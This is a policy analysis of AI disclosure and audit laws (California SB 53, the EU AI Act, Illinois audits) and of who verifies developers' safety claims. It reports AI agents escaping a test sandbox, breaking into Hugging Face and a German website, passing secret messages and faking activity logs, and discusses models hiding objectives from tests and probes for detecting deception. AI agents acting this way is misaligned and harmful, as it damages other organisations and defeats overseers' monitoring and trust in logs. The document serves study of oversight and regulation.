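A law that used such a standard would also need a way to adopt new versions of it. When American federal agencies write a private standard into a regulation, they can adopt only a particular edition, so they must issue another rule for each new version. California would have to give some agency the power to approve new versions, because under SB 53 its Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the law's definitions.

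## Do the new duties change what developers disclose, and who checks it?

There is little evidence so far that the new laws have changed what developers disclose. California's duties have applied for eleven months and the EU's for sixteen, but neither California nor the EU is known to have fined a developer under them. Most of what the public knows about the year's worst incident came from OpenAI, investigators it invited, and state officials using older laws.

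### Did OpenAI break its own safety framework?

In early February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing it without safeguards that the framework required at that level, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The group argued that OpenAI had therefore broken SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

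The Midas Project thinks a high cybersecurity rating is enough to require the safeguards, but OpenAI says they apply only if the model also has long-range autonomy, meaning that it can work independently for long periods. OpenAI admits that the framework's wording is "ambiguous" and says it clarified the meaning in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. It also judged that the model lacked this autonomy.

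That judgement is open to question too. OpenAI has no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' opinions. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped public benchmarks for autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find the wording ambiguous.

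OpenAI says it is confident it complied. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no public ruling or penalty has followed.

A vague framework now gives the company that wrote it a legal advantage, because if a promise has two plausible meanings, the attorney general has to persuade a court that the stricter one is right. A developer must justify a material change to its framework, but not a clarification of the existing wording. OpenAI's statement in the system card could be either. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose its own safety plan and change it, as long as it follows the current version and is honest about it.

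### Why didn't SB 53 cover the attack on Hugging Face?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Mission Local).

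The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The table compares these definitions with what is publicly known about the attack.

| Incident the law covers | What happened in July | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes to them or theft of them, that leads to death or injury | Agents entered another company's servers, with no known injuries | No |
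| Harm from a catastrophic risk that becomes real | No known harm near the law's scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | No |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control of the agents, with no known injuries | No |
| Deception of the developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs | Arguably |

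The third row comes closest to what most people would call the incident, and only the lack of an injury rules it out. According to ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law*, the previous year's bill would have required developers to report all incidents, while SB 53 requires reports only in cases of physical harm. The claim about SB 53 is slightly too strong, because the fourth kind of incident doesn't require any harm.

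The fourth row is harder to dismiss than Snow's answer suggests. The law excludes deception in a test "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's test was supposed to measure hacking skill, not whether agents would falsify their own logs, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply. The remaining question is whether the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the law doesn't explain how to judge that. About 1,200 agents found an unauthorised message board and 700 joined the attack. An official could reasonably call this either a sign of much greater danger or an unusually elaborate attempt to cheat on a test.

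Snow also spoke about two weeks before METR and Redwood Research, another research group, published their findings about the hidden messages and faked logs. In September, a spokesperson for his office still told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it doesn't explain why this incident didn't meet the fourth definition. New York and Illinois use the same four definitions, so officials there could face the same question.

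OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*, sooner than a 15-day deadline would have required. But OpenAI had not voluntarily disclosed a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website when Reuters linked the company to it in September. Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover that incident either.

Other American laws only partly fill this gap. Companies listed on a stock exchange have four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident once they decide that it matters to investors (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). Every state also requires companies to tell people about certain leaks of their personal data. But a developer that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell anyone if there is no data breach, effect on investors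 or harm to consumers.

#### Proposed changes

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major developer to request changes to the law. Under the wording Engadget quotes, the monitoring OpenAI wants would cover only conduct that could both get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The attack on Hugging Face meets both conditions, but an agent that takes over a public website to pass messages might meet only the first.

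The quoted proposal would also require monitoring but not reporting. Unless legislators also changed the definition of a critical safety incident, a developer could detect an attack and still have no duty to tell the state. The shorter, 48-hour deadline that Governor Newsom's experts recommended in November has the same limit, because it would apply only to incidents the law covers.

Monitoring can be expensive. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared specialises in AI control systems, warns that similar requirements could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but adds that they may be necessary anyway. It isn't clear that a small company should be exempt because it can't afford to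 monitor an agent capable of breaking into other people's computers.

#### Officials used other laws

Several state attorneys general began asking questions without waiting for a report under SB 53. In a multistate letter on August 4, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) criticised OpenAI for failing to confirm that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on the company on September 29 (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). His office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

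Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* notes that a subpoena doesn't mean investigators have found a violation. Bonta then sued OpenAI in November. As the Los Angeles Times describes them, the claims don't depend on whether the attack was reportable. Florida's attorney general has separately asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless outsiders oversee it.

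Officials can learn more through these powers than from an incident report, because a company has to answer a subpoena's questions instead of writing its own short description. But officials usually need to know that something has happened before they can investigate it, and incident reports are meant to give them that notice.

### What has the EU asked developers?

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal information requests in late August 2026, weeks after it gained the power to enforce its rules. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them August 24, while Mondaq gives August 29. The earlier date seems more likely, because Mätzler's firm represents companies covered by the rules and August 29 was a Saturday.

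Mondaq describes two sets of requests, one of which asked about safety and security, including outside evaluations, protection against threats from people and from AI, and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed training-data summary or joined the AI Office's informal talks on compliance. This is the clearest sign of how many companies may be ignoring a disclosure duty, though some may not be late, because the deadline for older models is August 2027.

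The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq says a company can decline a simple request about an AI system built on a model, but a developer that ignores a request about a general-purpose model, or gives a misleading or incomplete answer, risks the same maximum fine as for breaking the rules. If the answers aren't good enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, order changes and, in serious cases, restrict the model's sale in the EU.

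By November, the Commission had followed up with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

California's emergency office receives reports of incidents that fit the law's definitions. The European Commission can request whatever it needs to check compliance, so narrow definitions limit it less. But the public may learn little from these requests, because the AI Office must keep confidential information secret.

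Several campaign groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers want the Commission to go further. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, they say the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want officials to be able to check claims about computing power and test results, and to follow up unsatisfactory answers with evaluations, fines or removal from the market.

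### Have system cards changed?

No published study compares the content of system cards before and after these laws took effect. In February 2026, SB 53's sponsor, Scott Wiener, said it was too soon to judge the law (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that oversees the subject, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

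California's first yearly report on incidents is due in 2027, as is one from the attorney general on warnings from employees of AI developers. These reports may show whether companies use the new channels, but not whether system cards have improved.

A good study of SB 53's effect would compare items the law requires, such as the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, with items it doesn't, such as a sample test question or a margin of error. A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading. System cards might have grown more detailed without any law, because models became more dangerous or because customers asked more questions after the attack on Hugging Face.

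Suppose reviewers check ten items of each kind in the same developers' cards. Before the law, the average card contains five of the required items and four of the others. A year later, it contains eight and five. The estimated effect of the law is

(8 − 5) − (5 − 4) = 2 items.

Required items rose by three, while the others rose by one without being required, so the study's estimate of the law's effect would be two. This assumes that both groups would have risen equally without the law. The estimate could be too low if developers that had to write more about one subject chose to write more about everything.

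The "before" cards should date from before August 2025, when the EU's duties began. Reed and colleagues' STREAM scores for three reports from spring 2025 would be a useful starting point. Reviewers who didn't know a card's date would be less likely to see improvement just because they expected it. With so few developers, one company's decision could still change the result. It would also be hard to separate California's influence from the EU's, because the largest developers are subject to both.

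The new duties are most likely to affect disclosure at companies that used to disclose little. IBM, which ranked first in the 2025 Transparency Index, had less room to improve than xAI, which tied for last. The most important change could therefore be hard to see in average scores.

Researchers could also measure how late developers publish model cards. Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after the public gained access to the model, whereas SB 53 requires a report no later than deployment. But the law's definition of deployment excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model. A company might argue that a public "experimental" release fits this exception, although the argument would be weak if anyone could use the model for ordinary work.

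Zhu's measure of unannounced framework changes would be another way to test whether SB 53's requirement to justify material changes works. If it does, companies should leave a smaller share of changes unannounced in revisions made since January 2026.

### How can a company comply without informing anyone?

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why compulsory disclosure can fail. The paper is about training data, but its argument also applies to safety documentation.

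The first is a "specification gap" between the purpose of a rule and the information it requires. Suppose a novelist wants to know whether a company trained a model on her book. A summary that lists "books" among the sources won't tell her. She needs to submit the text and get a yes or no answer, an ability Shen and colleagues call membership access. The Commission hopes that training-data summaries will help copyright holders find out whether developers used their work, but a general description can only partly do this.

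An "enforcement gap" appears when nobody checks that the disclosure is accurate. The novelist could ask the model to recite her book, but if it couldn't, that would be weak evidence that it wasn't trained on the book, because a model can memorise a text without repeating it on request. Checking that a developer listed all its sources is also harder than checking that it used the ones it listed.

The third problem is an "impact gap", where accurate information doesn't change what developers do or what the public understands. The novelist might learn that the company used her book but be unable to do anything about it.

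An invented transparency report shows how this could happen with safety:

> We assessed Heron 3 for catastrophic risks under our framework, and the results were below our thresholds. One outside evaluator took part. We also completed the other steps in our framework.

These four sentences touch on all four subjects that a large developer must summarise under SB 53. The company could argue that it has complied, although an attorney general might call this too thin to be a summary. Readers don't learn which tests the company ran, what the thresholds were or whether the outside evaluator agreed with the result. California doesn't require the company to send officials a fuller version. The sentences make clear only that the company considers its model safe enough to release, which readers could already infer from the release.

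System cards from Anthropic and OpenAI contain far more than the legal minimum. That minimum matters more for a company that would prefer to publish nothing, or for one that has published a lot and starts to cut back.

### Who checks what developers write?

SB 53 requires a large developer to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but the developer can comply by reporting that it used none. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that without independent verification the state would enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues instead that the law leaves room for experiment because it sticks to disclosure and incident reports.

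An outside reviewer can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised and reported them accurately, without prescribing which tests to run. Such a check would have helped in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The Reason Foundation's concern about rigid technical rules is reasonable, since even respected tests can become obsolete within months, but this kind of check doesn't require such rules.

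*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, says that under SB 53 companies design their own precautions and government bodies verify their claims. So far, California has more company precautions than government verification. The report says the state needs to strengthen its evaluation system and ensure officials get enough information about serious incidents. It also discloses that one of its writers now works for California's emergency office and another for Anthropic, while an adviser has moved to OpenAI. California will struggle to recruit experts with no connection to the companies they check.

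#### Investigators whom the developer invites

OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine the July attack, and the two groups published much of what outsiders know about how the agents coordinated. But OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. According to Mission Local, the investigators could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how extensive its security failures were or how effectively it responded.

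Their report can therefore be accurate without addressing whether OpenAI ignored a warning, the question that matters most to a regulator. A company with no duty to admit investigators can refuse them if it dislikes their conditions.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. Evaluators inside a company could watch problems develop, whereas METR and Redwood had to reconstruct an attack from records. But these promises are voluntary, and unless a law or binding contract sets the terms, each company can decide which evaluators to admit, what they see and publish, and when they leave.

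#### Auditors whom the law requires

Illinois passed the country's first law requiring outside safety auditors for AI developers, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). From 2028, a developer must be audited, but it can choose a lenient auditor, a weakness shared with financial auditing.

Two California bills address who is qualified to do this work. The 2025 version of Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors, with a way to report misconduct. A register could expose a bad auditor, but it doesn't by itself require any developer to hire an auditor. The 2025 version of state senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 proposed state approval for private organisations that would verify the safety of AI models. State approval sets a minimum standard, but if developers can choose among the approved organisations, those organisations will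 have some reason to compete by being lenient.

California has already passed a law requiring outside audits for another kind of AI risk. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, which requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

Who chooses the auditor matters more than who pays. If the state collected a fee from every developer and assigned the auditors, an auditor would have less reason to fear losing work after an unfavourable report. State officials might choose the auditors under California's November recommendations, but they would also have to protect the auditors' access. An independent auditor who sees only what the developer selects may miss the same problems as one the developer invited.

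#### Government officials

The table compares Illinois's future auditors with the official bodies that receive developers' documents.

| Checker | Who chooses it | Who pays | What it can see | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois auditor, from 2028 | The developer | The developer | Unredacted versions of the public documents | A redacted audit report |
| California's emergency office | State law | The state | Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks | Anonymised yearly figures |
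| New York's regulator, from 2027 | State law | Developers pay a share | Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks | Anonymised yearly reports, from 2028 |
| EU AI Office | EU law | Public funds | Full Framework and Model Report, more information on request, and the model itself if necessary | Some enforcement measures |

The AI Office has the broadest access. Mätzler reports that the office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. Whistleblowers may be especially useful, because an employee knows which tests a company ran but didn't report.

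Developers help fund New York's regulator, but they can't replace it with a more lenient one. California's office can read incident reports closely, but SB 53 doesn't give it a routine way to verify them.

### Can tests verify that a model is safe?

Even a well-funded independent checker may be unable to verify some claims. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioural tests can't rule out a hidden objective. A model that conceals such an objective throughout a test gives the same answers as a model without one.

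Seth and Sankarapu object to claims that something dangerous is absent. A test can still show that a model has a dangerous skill, for example if the model writes a working cyberattack. They also accept ordinary tests for narrow claims about bias and reliability.

A small calculation shows how much depends on whether the model can recognise the test. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that a model without one always passes. If a model with a hidden objective also passes every time, a pass leaves the chance at 10%. If it gives itself away in 60% of tests, the chance after a pass falls to

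(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 4%.

The test is useful only in the second case. The developer may not know which case applies, and the danger grows as models get better at recognising tests.

Seth and Sankarapu want outside evaluators to look inside the model as well. One method is a linear probe, a simple program trained to recognise patterns in a model's internal activity. In one study they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Probes require access to the model's internal workings, which outside evaluators don't routinely get.

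Probes would not settle the matter either. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, a probe that catches 95% of deceptive responses and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones would, in 100,000 responses, flag 95 deceptive ones and 999 honest ones. Only about 9% of its warnings would be correct. That might be good enough to choose responses for closer inspection, but not to certify a model as honest. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that these methods can't yet close the gap on their own.

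The best reply to Seth and Sankarapu's argument is that SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risks, manage them and describe what they did, but not to prove that a hidden objective is absent. A developer can reduce the danger from a model it doesn't fully trust by limiting the model's access to computers and monitoring its actions. They also say that SB 53 lost the civil penalties in SB 1047, which overstates the change because SB 53 has civil penalties of its own.

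This reply is a better defense of the law than of how some people read system cards. Readers shouldn't take "We found no evidence of a hidden objective" to mean that there isn't one, because the tests could have missed it. A good report would include an estimate of how likely the tests were to find a hidden objective if it existed.

Outside checkers can also verify many precautions without looking inside a model. In July, the agents reached the internet through a flaw in software that was supposed to keep them isolated. An auditor could have tried to escape the same environment before OpenAI put the agents in it.
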